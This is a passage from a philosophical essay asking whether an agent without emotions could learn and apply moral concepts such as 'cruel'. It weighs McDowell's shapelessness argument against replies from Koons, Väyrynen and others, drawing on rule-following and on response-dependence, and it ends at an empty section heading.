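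The foreigner's puzzlement does not show that he would have to share that way of life. If someone explained that the son is trying to keep his parents cheerful in their old age, the foreigner might then recognize piety in another son who does so by telling jokes. But McDowell's answer does show that people could agree about new cases even if the cases share no non-evaluative pattern. Suppose a hundred children learn "cruel" from the same twenty cases and then agree about the twenty-first. The acts may share some non-evaluative feature that any careful learner would find. Or the children may be alike in a way that leads them all to group the new act with the old ones, much as people with similar palates agree about which new dishes are too bitter.

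We could test these explanations better by teaching the same twenty cases to a learner with a different nature, since more agreement among humans, who share a nature, would not show which explanation is right. If the learner had no feelings and still agreed with the children about new cases, the children's shared feelings could not be the only thing that makes such agreement possible. If it failed to agree, the result would be harder to interpret, because it might have needed more cases.

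### Two naturalist proposals

Ethical naturalists hold that moral properties are part of the natural world that the sciences study. Some have tried to say which natural pattern moral concepts pick out. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), starts with what is good for a person, which is roughly what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her situation. He imagines a traveller who feels ill and homesick and longs for a glass of milk. The traveller is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of him would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

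If a person's good consists in that, "best for the child" need not be an obstacle in Kirchin's example. A learner could ask what the child would want for herself if she fully understood tooth decay and how long her hurt feelings would last. The answer would depend on facts about teeth, feelings and informed desires, and a purely cognitive agent could investigate all of these without having to want anything itself.

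Railton explains moral rightness in terms of what people would rationally approve of if they were fully informed and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. He does not claim that this is what "right" already means to ordinary speakers. Critics can object that the standard sometimes picks out the wrong acts. For instance, it might favour humiliating a man if a large enough crowd would enjoy it. Väyrynen, who cites Railton as an example of a reductive naturalist, notes that reductionists can reply to such objections that we should try to get the evaluative facts right and be willing to revise our views about what our evaluative words apply to. An agent that followed Railton's standard might therefore be correct when it disagreed with its teachers, but it might also have learned the wrong standard, and the disagreement alone would not show which was the case.

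Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) describes a looser pattern. Boyd thinks goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, including friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life and the enjoyment of art. These goods tend to support one another. People who cooperate are more likely to become friends, for example, and friends find it easier to cooperate. Attitudes of mutual respect and institutions such as democracy help hold the cluster together. Acts, policies and character traits are good to the extent that they promote these goods or strengthen whatever sustains them.

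Boyd models this on biological species. Tigers typically have stripes and four legs, but a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. No single visible feature makes something a tiger, but the features occur together because tigers inherit them from common ancestors. Boyd's cluster therefore has an advantage over the either-or list of features that games share. Because causes hold its features together, a learner has some reason to expect what she learned from old cases to carry over to new ones.

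It is less clear that Boyd supplies the kind of pattern McDowell doubts, one that can be picked out without evaluative words. Philosophers of science treat species as natural kinds, and if Boyd is right, goodness is one too. But as Väyrynen observes, a naturalist who does not try to reduce moral properties to others can accept shapelessness. A property may belong to the natural world even if people can pick it out only with evaluative words, and "friendship" and "respect" may already be such words. A purely cognitive agent could study how isolation affects health, or how trust affects cooperation. But it would also have to distinguish a real friendship from a useful alliance, and Boyd's theory does not guarantee that it could do this in non-evaluative terms.

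### What follows for a purely cognitive agent

The easiest case for the agent would be a concept with a simple non-evaluative pattern. Väyrynen thinks "selfish" may be close to this once the context has fixed a standard. Suppose a person is selfish if he prefers a benefit for himself to one that is more than a certain number of times larger for others. Insiders tell the agent that preferring one's own benefit is selfish when the others would have gained ten times as much, but not when they would have gained twice as much. The threshold must then be between two and ten. Asking about six halves that range, and two more such questions narrow it to a width of one. The agent can learn the rest of the word's use in that context without feeling anything about greed.

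However, the threshold for selfishness varies with context. Behavior that counts as selfish between brothers sharing a cake may not count as selfish between firms bidding for a contract. The agent could learn each threshold from people's judgments in that setting, but to predict the threshold in an unfamiliar setting, it would probably have to understand why people object to selfishness there. Väyrynen thinks that many concepts with several dimensions, perhaps including courage and moral goodness, also have a non-evaluative pattern once the context fixes which qualities matter and how much weight each has. An agent would have more to learn in these cases and might still be unable to predict the weights in advance.

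If a pattern exists but is extremely complicated, humans might detect it through their emotions. Pity might let someone recognize in a second an act of cruelty that would otherwise take a very long calculation to identify. People without pity might then be poor judges of cruelty, but this would reflect the limits of human thought. An agent with enough examples and computing power could use the same pattern without feeling pity.

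The agent would face a different problem if shapelessness is true of the acts themselves. It could not then learn "cruel" by sorting acts according to their non-evaluative features. It would have to use evaluative similarities, and whether it could recognize these without feeling anything is a separate question. Roberts discusses an example from Blackburn in which an attitude helps decide what a word covers. People who despise fat people might say "fat" with a sneer, but not apply the word to the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti because they admire him so much in other ways. An agent that had learned only to recognize fat people would wrongly include Pavarotti. It would do better if it also worked out what the speakers admire and how much admiration it takes to outweigh their contempt. It would have to treat their attitudes as evidence, but the example gives no reason to think that it would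 have to despise or admire anyone itself.

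## The reply that one needs the concept, not the emotion

Suppose cruel acts have no non-evaluative pattern, so that nobody could pick them out by their non-evaluative features alone. Koons denies that this would give us any reason to think an agent needs emotions to follow the concept of cruelty. He accepts that the pattern is missing ("for I think this is true"), which is more than McDowell claimed. He also thinks emotions probably help people make moral judgements.

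### A hidden premise

Koons accepts that a learner who describes the kicked dog and the starved prisoner only in natural terms will not know what to say about the forged letters, and that she needs the concept of cruelty itself to go on to new cases. He attributes to McDowell the further conclusion that the learner must share our affective nature. That conclusion requires the premise that an agent with only cognitive capacities cannot grasp a concept unless the things it applies to form a recognizable kind at the natural level. Koons thinks this premise is unsupported and probably false.

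Without it, he says, the argument shows only that "we need the supervening concept to grasp the supervening concept". That conclusion rules out one way of learning, even though it sounds empty. People can learn "bachelor" by being told that it applies to unmarried men. If "cruel" has no natural pattern, nobody can learn it from a definition in natural terms. A learner has to acquire it as a concept in its own right, from examples, corrections and her teachers' explanations. On this reading, McDowell's argument gives no reason why an agent without emotions could not learn it that way.

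Koons offers the concept of belief as a counterexample to the hidden premise. A woman and a machine may both believe that a shop is closed, though her belief depends on nerve cells and the machine's might depend on electric charges in a chip. Koons thinks that an infinite variety of machines could have beliefs, and that these states would have nothing in common except being beliefs. A list of them in physical terms would look as miscellaneous as a list of cruel acts in non-evaluative terms. Yet it seems that nobody needs a particular emotion to apply "belief" correctly. Someone who had never felt pity or shame could still tell that a man rattling the shop's door believes it might be open.

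One counterexample refutes a general premise. Koons also mentions the murderer Robert Harris, who knew his actions were wrong and did not care, but the point about belief doesn't depend on facts about such people.

However, the example doesn't show that cruelty is like belief, because a concept could lack a natural pattern and also require an emotion. Koons allows that some minds may be unable to grasp some concepts. In a footnote, he says that damage to the left parietal lobe can leave people confused about left and right, which he takes to mean that they have lost both concepts. If an injury can remove the concept "left", then perhaps a being without emotions could never acquire "cruel". But we would need evidence for this, and the lack of a natural pattern isn't evidence, because "left" hardly lacks one and "belief" may well lack one.

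### The parallel with scientific theories

Koons clarifies McDowell's argument by comparing it with one by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars about the entities that scientific theories introduce, such as molecules. The observations that such an entity explains may have no observable feature in common. For example, the pressure in a car's tyres rises on a hot day, the smell of coffee crosses a still room, and specks of dust jitter in a drop of water. Nobody would group these together just by looking, but someone who knows that matter consists of moving molecules can see why they belong together, and can also predict that a balloon will shrink in the freezer. Without the theory, the earlier observations would not justify that prediction.

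As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains, Sellars was attacking a "layer-cake" picture of science. The bottom layer is particular observations, the middle layer is generalizations about observable things, and the top layer is theories, which organize the generalizations but which scientists could in principle do without. Sellars thought that scientists could instead do without the generalizations, because theories explain both why those generalizations work and where they fail.

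His example is the Boyle-Charles law. For one mole of gas, PV = RT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and R a constant. So if the temperature stays the same, doubling the pressure halves the volume. Someone who had measured gases only under ordinary conditions would expect the halving to continue. But if a gas is a cloud of molecules, it cannot continue forever, because the molecules themselves take up room. The van der Waals equation, (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT, allows for this. Here b represents the room the molecules take up and a their attraction to one another. As V shrinks towards b, the pressure needed to squeeze the gas further rises without limit. Sellars, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a theory explains why things obey such laws "to the extent that they do".

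The concept of a molecule brings together observations that look unrelated, and people need the concept to recognize new cases, but nobody thinks they also need particular emotions. This parallel helps Koons's case, though he does not offer it as a counterexample.

People often detect cruelty at once, as most would in the neighbour's letters. The parallel also weakens this as a reason for thinking that they must detect it by feeling, because training can make a judgement immediate without making it emotional. Sellars thought, for example, that a trained physicist who looks into a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which particles leave visible trails, "just sees" the track of an alpha particle as directly as a child sees a dog.

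A teacher can state the theory of molecules, and a student can use it to work out what will happen to the balloon. But an agent without emotions can learn "cruel" in the same way only if there is a comparable body of claims about cruelty.

### Whether "cruel" has a role like that of "belief"

A similar worry applies to Koons's own example. Beliefs may have no physical feature in common, but they have typical causes and effects. Seeing a sign on the door tends to make people believe that the shop is closed, and if they want bread, that belief tends to make them go to another shop. Functionalists think a state is a belief because it has a role of this kind. If they are right, beliefs share a pattern that isn't physical, and a purely cognitive agent could learn the word "belief" by learning the role. This would weaken Koons's example, because he needs a concept with no lower-level pattern of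 any kind.

Functionalism about the mind holds that words for mental states get their meanings from their roles in folk psychology, a theory of the mind that ordinary people hold without necessarily being able to state it. Inspired by this view, Jackson and Pettit propose in *Moral Functionalism* that moral words get their meanings from their roles in folk morality. On their account, an act is morally right if and only if it has the property that plays the "morally right" role in that theory.

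Folk morality contains several kinds of claims. Some connect ordinary facts with moral verdicts, such as the claim that hurting someone for fun is cruel. Some connect moral words with one another, such as the claims that cruel acts are usually wrong and that someone who often acts cruelly is not kind. Others connect verdicts with action, such as the claim that people who think an act cruel tend to want to stop it. To define "cruel", a functionalist replaces all the moral words with letters. Hurting someone for fun is X, X acts are usually Y, someone who often does X acts is not Z, and people who think an act X tend to want to stop it. "Cruel" then refers to the property that replaces X when the letters are replaced by the set of properties that best fits all the claims together. A realistic definition would be enormously longer, but it would still contain no moral words, because the functionalist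 replaces them all at once.

A purely cognitive agent could learn such a list. Some of the claims would mention indignation or shame, but the agent could know that cruelty makes people indignant without ever being indignant, just as a doctor can know that a broken rib hurts without having had one. The list would presumably also include claims about deceiving people about those they love and using someone's hopes for one's own amusement. The agent could conclude from these that the neighbour's letters are cruel even though the old man is happier, and it would have a reason to hesitate over the friend who writes out of pity.

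If the theory is right, however, it may help the agent in a way Koons did not intend. Jackson thinks the property that plays a moral role could also be described in non-moral terms. In that case, moral concepts have a pattern after all, and Koons would not have needed to grant that they lack one. If McDowell is right that there is no such pattern, there may be no single non-moral property for the list to pick out. The agent could still learn how people reason from one claim to another, but we could be less sure that this would give the right answer in every new case.

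"Cruel" also has a different role from "belief". Beliefs have their effects whether or not anyone thinks of them as beliefs. But as long as the old man does not find out that his daughter didn't write the letters, he behaves exactly as he would if she had. The letters seem to be cruel because they deserve condemnation, whether or not anyone condemns them. An agent that learned only what people actually condemn would also learn their mistakes.

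Moral functionalists reply that the relevant theory is mature folk morality, which is what would remain if people criticized their moral opinions until they had removed the inconsistencies. The agent would then have to work out how that criticism would go. Suppose people believe that a man cannot be wronged by something he never finds out about, but also that it is wrong to make a fool of someone behind his back. They will have to give up or qualify one of these beliefs. If they decide by looking for consequences they cannot accept, the agent may be able to follow their reasoning. But they may find a consequence unacceptable partly because of how they feel when they imagine being the old man. The agent would then need to predict the effect of a feeling it had never had. That might be difficult, though people do predict reactions they do not share, as when someone who is not afraid of spiders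 hides one from a friend who is.

Critics also object to moral functionalism as a theory of meaning. They imagine a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" to guide their conduct much as we do, but where their folk morality picks out a different property. If the theory were correct, "right" would mean different things on the two planets, and people from the two planets who argued about whether an act was right would be talking past one another. It seems more natural to say that they would disagree. This objection is less of a problem for the agent, which could learn both uses of the word and predict which acts the two groups would argue about, though it would still have to work out which group was right.

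None of this saves the premise that Koons rejects. If "belief" has no complete definition in terms of its role, it is still a concept that has no pattern at the lower level and requires no emotion. If it has such a definition, an opponent needs to explain why an agent without emotions could learn the role of "belief" but not that of "cruel". The opponent would have to explain what emotions do in the moral case, and the lack of a pattern does not explain that.

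### Why shapelessness is not special to morality

Väyrynen generalizes the reply. Kirchin assumes that ethical concepts, unlike the concept of a monarch, are special because other descriptions of the things they apply to cannot fully capture them. Väyrynen thinks the same can be true of any term whose extension we cannot specify without using the term itself. Such terms are very common, and philosophers have had notorious trouble defining even "horse" and "red" in other words.

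One of Väyrynen's examples is "painful". We seem to need to understand the word to say which experiences it applies to, but he does not think it is evaluative. He adds examples from morphology, the study of the forms and structures of organisms, in case anyone doubts that psychological terms are a fair comparison. Knocking out a gene may make no difference to how an organism develops, because other genes can do the same work, while removing a small group of cells may disrupt development badly. A newt that loses the lens of an eye can grow a new one from the iris, although the original lens grew from a different tissue. So a biologist might be unable to say in terms of genes and molecules what all the instances of a structure have in common. Väyrynen concludes that such examples show at most that we cannot reduce a property to something we can describe without the term for it. They don't show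 that the term is evaluative, and the same is true of "cruel".

The two examples are very different for a purely cognitive agent. A biologist can recognize a lens without any particular feelings about it. But a person who had never felt pain might not fully understand "painful", even if she knew that burns and toothache make people wince. "Red" may be similar, if understanding it fully requires having seen colours. So some concepts that we cannot define in other terms may require a special kind of experience, while others do not. We cannot infer whether "cruel" requires such experience just from our inability to define it in other terms. The biological terms therefore support Koons better than "painful" does.

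Väyrynen uses his point to pose a dilemma for philosophers who draw large conclusions from shapelessness, for instance that non-cognitivism is false or that there are no moral principles. If shapelessness also occurs outside ethics, it is unclear why it should have such consequences within ethics when it has no comparable ones elsewhere. If these philosophers think it is special to evaluative concepts, they face the problem that more general facts about language already explain their examples.

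He supports the first half of the dilemma by comparing ethics with the philosophy of mind. If pains and beliefs shared no similarity that we could describe in non-mental terms, this would not show that the mind is something over and above the physical world. Functionalists can accept this lack of similarity because they think very different physical systems can play the same role. So can followers of Donald Davidson, who held that every particular mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect the two kinds.

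The same reasoning applies to the inference that moral concepts require emotions because they are shapeless. If that inference were sound, biologists would need special emotions to recognize a lens. "Cruel" might be shapeless for a different reason from "lens", and emotion might be part of that reason, but this would need a separate argument.

McDowell could accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. He thinks people can grasp even a mathematical rule only through inclinations they acquire in training. Someone who has learned to add two finds it obvious to write 1,002 after 1,000, but a pupil with different inclinations might find it obvious to write 1,004. If every concept depends on a shared practice in this way, McDowell can say that shapelessness matters in ethics because it matters everywhere. Väyrynen replies that this view is highly controversial and that most others who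 rely on shapelessness express no sympathy for it. The view also would not show that grasping moral concepts requires emotion. The inclination to write 1,002 is not a feeling like pity or shame, so an agent might have all the inclinations that arithmetic requires and no emotions.

### Dancy's rejoinder

Jonathan Dancy, a defender of particularism, suggests a reason to think that belief and biology are the wrong comparisons. In a passage that Väyrynen quotes, he places moral concepts among concepts "whose point is given by some human interest or concern". He thinks that people cannot grasp the extension of such a concept without engaging with that concern. Croom quotes Dancy's related remark that someone from another culture who did not see the evaluative point of a thick concept could not predict its local use from descriptive similarities alone.

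Väyrynen notes that Dancy says little about what puts a concept in this class. Väyrynen assumes that it includes "funny" and "tasty", and perhaps words for useful things, such as "car" and "knife". He replies that "painful" and the biological terms also resist definition in other words, though they do not reflect any specifically human concern, so this resistance is not evidence that a concept belongs to Dancy's class. That is a good reply to an argument from shapelessness. But Dancy could have other reasons for including "cruel", since people plausibly have the concept because they care about suffering and contempt.

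Even if Dancy is right about that, much depends on what it takes to engage with a concern. An agent that never ate or cut anything could still learn what people want knives for. Knowing about the human interest in cutting things would be enough for it to recognise a sharpened piece of volcanic glass with a strip of leather around one end as a knife, even though it looked nothing like a kitchen knife. "Funny" seems to require more. A man with no sense of humour might know that people laugh at puns and at pompous officials falling into ponds, but still be unable to predict which of two new jokes they will laugh at.

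"Cruel" has something in common with both "belief" and "funny". Someone who thinks the neighbour's letters are harmless may change her mind when a friend points out what the neighbour gets out of them and what the old man would think if he knew, whereas explaining a joke rarely makes it funny. This suggests that recognizing cruelty depends more on reasons than recognizing a good joke does, and a purely cognitive agent can follow reasons. But the friend's remarks might persuade only people who already feel something for the old man. Dancy's rejoinder therefore gives a reason to doubt that "cruel" works just like "belief", but it doesn't show that an agent would have to feel the concern itself.

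### What Koons concedes and what McDowell wrote

Koons agrees with McDowell that moral agency requires emotions of some kind, and he infers that if someone lacked the key emotions, nothing she did could fall under a moral concept. On this view, a purely cognitive agent might correctly judge that the neighbour's letters were cruel, but it would not be acting cruelly if it forged similar letters itself. This is plausible for cruelty, at least in this example, because an agent that enjoys nothing could not write the letters for the pleasure of watching the old man wait. It is less plausible for injustice. If the agent had to share out food among hungry people and gave it all to one of them for no reason, many people would call that unjust.

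The concession does not weaken Koons's reply, because he claims only that such an agent might be able to apply moral concepts to new cases. He also says he has not refuted McDowell's wider position, a middle way between cognitivism and non-cognitivism, and that McDowell is probably right to want such a middle way.

His reply works best against people who say explicitly that moral concepts require a particular sensibility. Croom says that to judge properly which acts are courageous, we need to share a perspective from which some acts are worthy of praise and others of contempt. He says that a racist who shows strength and determination in insulting people he despises need not be acting courageously. We may need an evaluative outlook to see why, but judging that an act is worthy of praise may not require feeling admiration. A tired examiner can judge that an essay deserves the top mark without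 being moved by it, though she has presumably admired other essays.

The reply is much weaker against McDowell's own words. In his passage about supervenience, McDowell concludes only that we may need to understand the moral term, which is almost exactly what Koons says the argument shows. Koons describes Harris as someone who applies moral concepts correctly but does not care about them. Such a person is not a counterexample to McDowell's passage about the outsider, because the outsider need not share the community's admiration. The example of belief is not a counterexample either, because people who are good at applying "belief" generally understand why we explain what others do by what they believe. A counterexample would have to be someone who could predict how a community will use a moral word in new cases without ever having tried to understand what its members see in the acts they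 admire or condemn.

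## What could connect moral concepts to emotion

Anyone who argues that moral concepts require emotion has to explain what emotion does when a person applies such a concept to a new case. Philosophers have looked for the link in at least three places: in what it takes to follow any rule, in the idea that cruelty depends partly on how people respond to it, and in how feelings direct attention. All three accounts could be true of human beings, and a purely cognitive agent might still be able to tell cruel acts from other acts.

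### The pupil who writes 1,004

Wittgenstein describes a pupil who is told to "add 2". The pupil continues the series correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. He has not lost concentration, and when his teacher points to the earlier numbers, he says he is going on in the same way.

The teacher had in mind a rule on which the nth number is 2n. The pupil may have been following a rule on which it is 2n up to the 500th place and 4n − 1,000 after that. Nothing he wrote before 1,004 ruled this out, because the two rules agree on the first 500 numbers and only then differ, giving 1,002 and 1,004 for the 501st. A longer test would not have helped, because infinitely many rules fit any list of examples. If the teacher checks the first k numbers, the formula 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − k) gives the right answer in every place she checks, whatever number c is, because one of the brackets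 is always zero. In the next place it gives the wrong answer unless c is zero.

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell argues that we gain no confidence in how a pupil will continue a series by supposing that his understanding is a mental mechanism that settles what he will do. Whatever the pupil does or says, including "Look, I'm adding 2 each time", is compatible with his going astray later. McDowell does not want to shake our confidence that an ordinary pupil will write 1,002 after 1,000, but he thinks our evidence for the mechanism is no better than our evidence that the pupil will write 1,002. He also imagines someone who writes 1,002 and 1,004 but feels that a mere habit has taken over, and no longer sees himself as doing the same thing as before. We do not expect that to happen either, and supposing there is a mechanism doesn't make us any more confident that it won't.

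McDowell thinks our confidence rests instead on Cavell's shared "routes of interest and feeling". Cavell's list also includes a sense of humour, of what is similar to what, and of what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness, and he calls all of this a "whirl of organism". McDowell says that people feel a kind of vertigo when they realize that nothing firmer than this keeps them consistent even in arithmetic, and that they console themselves by picturing rules as rails that run ahead of them.

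McDowell then considers hard cases, in which two people agree on every detail of the neighbour's letters but still disagree about whether they are cruel. One of them runs out of arguments and says, "But don't you see?" A critic may say that if she cannot state a general formula for cruelty, she is only expressing a reaction, not applying a concept. McDowell answers that a proof in arithmetic also depends on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, though the dependence is less obvious. So her having to appeal to what the other person sees does not show that there is no correct answer.

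McDowell applies the same view to moral teaching. A learner is given a few examples, with some explanation of why these are the thing to do, and then goes on to new cases unaided. This is remarkable, but McDowell thinks it would be at least as remarkable if the learner had guessed a universal formula from so little. He prefers to say that, given a common human nature, such teaching changes which similarities people are sensitive to. Human nature includes human emotions, which may be why he seems to be arguing that moral concepts depend on them.

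### The trouble with arithmetic

However, "add 2" depends on shared responses as much as "cruel" does, and an agent without emotions could surely learn to add. So the story of the pupil is no reason to think that grasping "cruel" requires emotion.

McDowell's defenders could say that different concepts draw on different parts of Cavell's list. Arithmetic needs a sense of which steps are alike, while "rebuke" needs a sense of what stings. That is plausible, but the oddity of writing 1,004 doesn't support this claim about rebukes, which should be tested by finding out how well people who lack the relevant feelings can use the word.

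McDowell himself notes that mathematics, unlike morality, has no hard cases, which he takes to mean that people share the relevant responses more fully there. Someone might add that irritable and placid people write the same numbers but often disagree about whether a remark was cruel. This is some evidence that temperament affects moral verdicts, but only weak evidence that the concept of cruelty requires emotion, since words with no special tie to emotion also have hard cases. Lawyers who feel the same way about scooters can still disagree about whether a child's scooter is a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

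Some philosophers sympathetic to Wittgenstein don't give emotion a special role. Brandhorst (2007), in *The Foundations of Practical Reason*, says that our ability to reason about what to do is based neither on reason "nor on sentiment". He thinks it rests on a practice that people grow into as they learn to use words like "good" and "wrong", and on the natural dispositions that let them take part. This view leaves open whether a being without feelings could take part.

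In 2001, Gerald Lang distinguished three arguments that McDowell draws from rule-following. The first starts from the claim that our concepts depend on human nature, the second starts from shapelessness, and the third opposes the Humean separation of belief from desire. Lang disputes all three and concludes that Wittgenstein's remarks leave these debates about morality as they were.

The argument from human nature matters most for the agent without emotions. If all concepts depend on human nature, moral concepts may be no more subjective than others, but this shared dependence cannot show that they are more emotional either. The argument against Hume has a similar gap. Wittgenstein may have shown that there is no neutral standpoint from which to insist that every state of mind is either a belief or a desire, but it would not follow that the ability to apply "cruel" combines belief and desire,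 any more than the ability to add does.

*Wittgenstein's rule-following considerations and moral particularism* (2009) points out that Wittgenstein denied that using words is like following a rule mechanically, but did not deny that rules govern their use. So his remarks do not exclude a rule for "cruel" that someone could write down and an agent could learn.

It also matters what the shared responses are supposed to explain. Dodd (2023), in *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity*, separates three questions: how people manage to follow rules, what makes it true that they are following one rule and not another that fits the same examples, and what makes a particular step correct. A common nature and training do much to answer the first two. In a 1984 paper, McDowell seems to appeal to them to answer the third too. He says that when we state that "diamonds are hard" is true if and only if diamonds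 are hard, we are "involved" even in the second half of the statement. Dodd objects that the hardness of diamonds would then depend partly on how people find it natural to talk. McGinn explains in *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* that McDowell rejects the crudest version of this view, on which whatever a community is inclined to say about a new case counts as correct.

If shared feelings only help humans learn what "cruel" means, a learner without those feelings might learn it in some other way. If the feelings also help determine which acts are cruel, that learner would have to find out about them, but it might do so by observation, as a naturalist learns the habits of birds.

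### Cruelty and colour

The idea that feelings help to determine which acts are cruel is usually explained by a comparison with colour. Philosophers have long distinguished primary qualities, such as shape, from secondary qualities, such as colour, taste and smell. A coin is round whatever anyone sees, but it is harder to say what it would be for a tomato to be red if red things did not look any particular way to anyone. Properties that involve our responses in this way are response-dependent. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, describes such a property as that of having some other property which causes us to respond in a characteristic way. A tomato has a surface that reflects certain wavelengths, and being red is having some surface or other that makes things look like that to us. Philosophers often state the idea as a biconditional, a sentence with "if and only if" in the middle:

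*x is red if and only if x would look red to people with normal sight in ordinary daylight.*

The simplest version for cruelty replaces the look with an emotion R, perhaps indignation on behalf of the victim:

*x is cruel if and only if x would make suitable judges feel R in suitable conditions.*

This can't be quite right, because what people feel about an act is easy to change without changing the act. A crowd that has come to enjoy itself at a public whipping feels no indignation. Millgram makes a related point about colour in *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*. A coat of paint between a red thing and the people looking at it can turn the thing green. If values were secondary qualities, we should be able to change them in a similar way. But a comic who makes a crowd laugh at a humiliation doesn't make it any less cruel.

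In *Values and Secondary Qualities*, McDowell uses the comparison with colour but changes it at this point. He restates the change in a later reply to a critic, *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006). Colours are linked to responses that they bring about, and values to responses that they merit. So the formula becomes:

*x is cruel if and only if x merits R from suitable judges.*

This version allows for widespread error. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, notes that on such a view slavery always merited outrage, even if at one time most people were incapable of feeling it. McDowell says that our conception of what values there are is a work in progress, and that no acceptable version of the view should imply that we already have everything right.

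David Wiggins defends a similar position in his essay *A Sensible Subjectivism?* According to Kyoto University's Japanese summary of the essay, he wanted to keep a form of subjectivism without falling into extreme relativism, and he thought Hume's version too limited to do this. He proposes that properties and responses come in pairs. For example, what is funny and the response of amusement have developed together. People start by laughing at certain things, then criticize one another's laughter, and end up with a sharper sense of what is funny and what sort of amusement it calls for.

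The definition of the funny is circular if we can explain the right sort of amusement only as the sort that funny things merit. Wiggins accepts this because he wants to clarify the concept by showing how it is connected to a feeling, not to reduce it to something else. But a circular definition like this is little help to a learner who has neither the concept nor the feeling.

### Whether one emotion goes with cruelty

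Koons thinks that no emotion can fill the place of R. He thinks we probably have more thick concepts than kinds of feeling, so we could not tell the concepts apart by the feelings. Anger may be appropriate towards both murder and cruelty, and the same theft may appropriately anger one person and disgust another. Thin concepts don't match particular emotions any better. He describes a Tibetan monk who survived an attack in which Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone in his monastery. The monk said he felt a deep sadness for the stain on the soldiers' souls, not for the loss of his companions. Other people would be angry or bitter about the same killings, and Koons thinks none of these reactions is mistaken. Incompetence, which need not be immoral, can also merit anger.

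Koons denies that an act is wrong if and only if it causes anger, disgust or sadness, because each of these emotions can also be a proper response to something that is not wrong. He concludes that emotions are human reactions to moral features that something other than emotion determines.

His main target is the version on which acts *cause* the response, but he says twice in footnotes that the variety of appropriate emotions is a problem for the "merits" version too. Wiggins might answer that the right response to cruelty is a specific kind of anger, felt at someone's indifference to, or enjoyment of, another's suffering. But the thought about suffering and enjoyment is what distinguishes this anger from anger at incompetence, and a purely cognitive agent can have that thought. Without the anger, the description still seems to distinguish the neighbour who writes the letters from a clumsy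 plumber.

### Having the response and knowing what merits it

Suppose Koons is wrong, and a single emotion does correspond to cruelty. Neither formula requires the person using the word to have that emotion. Both refer to suitable judges, and the person applying the word might not be one. Similarly, chocolate is poisonous to dogs because of how it affects a dog's body, and a vet can apply "poisonous to dogs" correctly although chocolate does her no harm. Croom quotes a definition by the philosopher Mark Johnston on which response-dependent concepts are those that depend on *concepts* of our responses. Read literally, this requires the agent to know what indignation is. Response-dependence does not settle whether the agent could know that without ever having been indignant, which is a question about the concept of indignation.

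On the version in which cruel acts cause indignation, the agent, much like the vet, has to study the judges. On McDowell's version, it has to know when indignation is warranted, and it can't learn that by surveying the judges, because they might all be wrong.

People can recognize when some emotions are merited without feeling them. The sea merits fear when it is dangerous, and a lifeguard who has not been afraid of water for thirty years can still tell from the wind and tide when it is. We can say what makes fear appropriate without mentioning fear, but nobody has managed to do the same for amusement.

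Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have recently defended a theory of what they call sentimental values. As Yao (2024) describes it, to call something disgusting is to claim that there is sufficient reason for some appropriately placed person, not necessarily the speaker, to feel disgust at it. Yao's examples of sentimental values are the amusing, the disgusting and the shameful. The list does not include cruelty, but it is not meant to be complete.

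Cruelty seems closer to danger than to humour, since people can usually give reasons for calling an act cruel. If those reasons fully explain why indignation is warranted, the agent can use them to work out when it is. McDowell's side would have to say that only someone capable of indignation sees that the reasons are strong enough. That might be true, but the formula with "merits" doesn't show it.

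McDowell's 2006 reply partly supports both sides. He says that some people might be blind to values, so that the presence of something valuable would not affect what they wanted. Other people want things because they recognize that the value calls for it. Their recognition comes before the desire and explains it, as one would expect if recognizing a value were an exercise of reason. But on the view he is defending, anyone who recognizes a value will also be moved by it, leaving aside weakness of will and the like. An agent with no motives at all would therefore not count as recognizing cruelty in his sense, however accurately it sorted cruel acts from kind ones. This limits what we may call recognition, but we would still need to explain how the agent sorted the acts accurately.

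### What people born blind know about colour

Studying what people born blind understand about colour is one way to test whether someone can follow a response-dependent concept without having the response. Locke thought that a person born blind might memorize facts about colours but could not understand them. Kim, Aheimer, Manrara and Bedny tested a version of this claim in 2021 by comparing adults born blind with sighted adults. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They also made similar inferences about objects that the researchers had invented, and gave similar explanations.

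So the blind participants knew less about which things have which colours, which sighted people can learn just by looking. But they had learned what colour does and why things have the colours they have, presumably in large part from what other people say, and they could apply this knowledge to things nobody had told them about. This is evidence against the general claim that a learner must have a response to reason well with a concept that depends on that response.

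People born blind still do not know what red looks like, or so most philosophers would say. They also cannot tell the colour of a new mug unless someone tells them or they use a device. Koons illustrates this second limitation with a fictional race of blind creatures that find their way by echoes, as bats do. When a human says that a woman is blushing, the creatures deny that anything about her has changed, and the human has no way to convince them. Koons uses the case to show that there can be facts which only some creatures are able to detect. It also shows how a learner may go wrong about new cases, and following a concept requires getting new cases right.

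The comparison with blindness is misleading in one way. The echo-locating creatures go wrong because information about the woman's face never reaches them. But the agent without emotions can read the letters, and it knows why the neighbour writes them and how the old man spends his mornings. A closer parallel would be a scientist who has never seen colours but has an instrument that measures how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. With enough labelled samples, she could learn which readings go with "red". She would find the grouping odd, because very different mixtures of light can look the same to human beings because of how our eyes work, so the things we call red have less in common physically than one might expect. But there are formulas for predicting which mixtures people with normal sight will match, and she could apply them without seeing anything.

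The scientist's success would depend on how simple the human eye is. Normal colour vision relies on three kinds of light-sensitive cell, so we can predict much of how a light will look from three numbers. Nobody has a comparably simple way to predict indignation. Her case shows that a learner can follow a response-dependent concept by modelling the response, but it doesn't show that a learner could model the response to cruelty.

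### Emotion and attention

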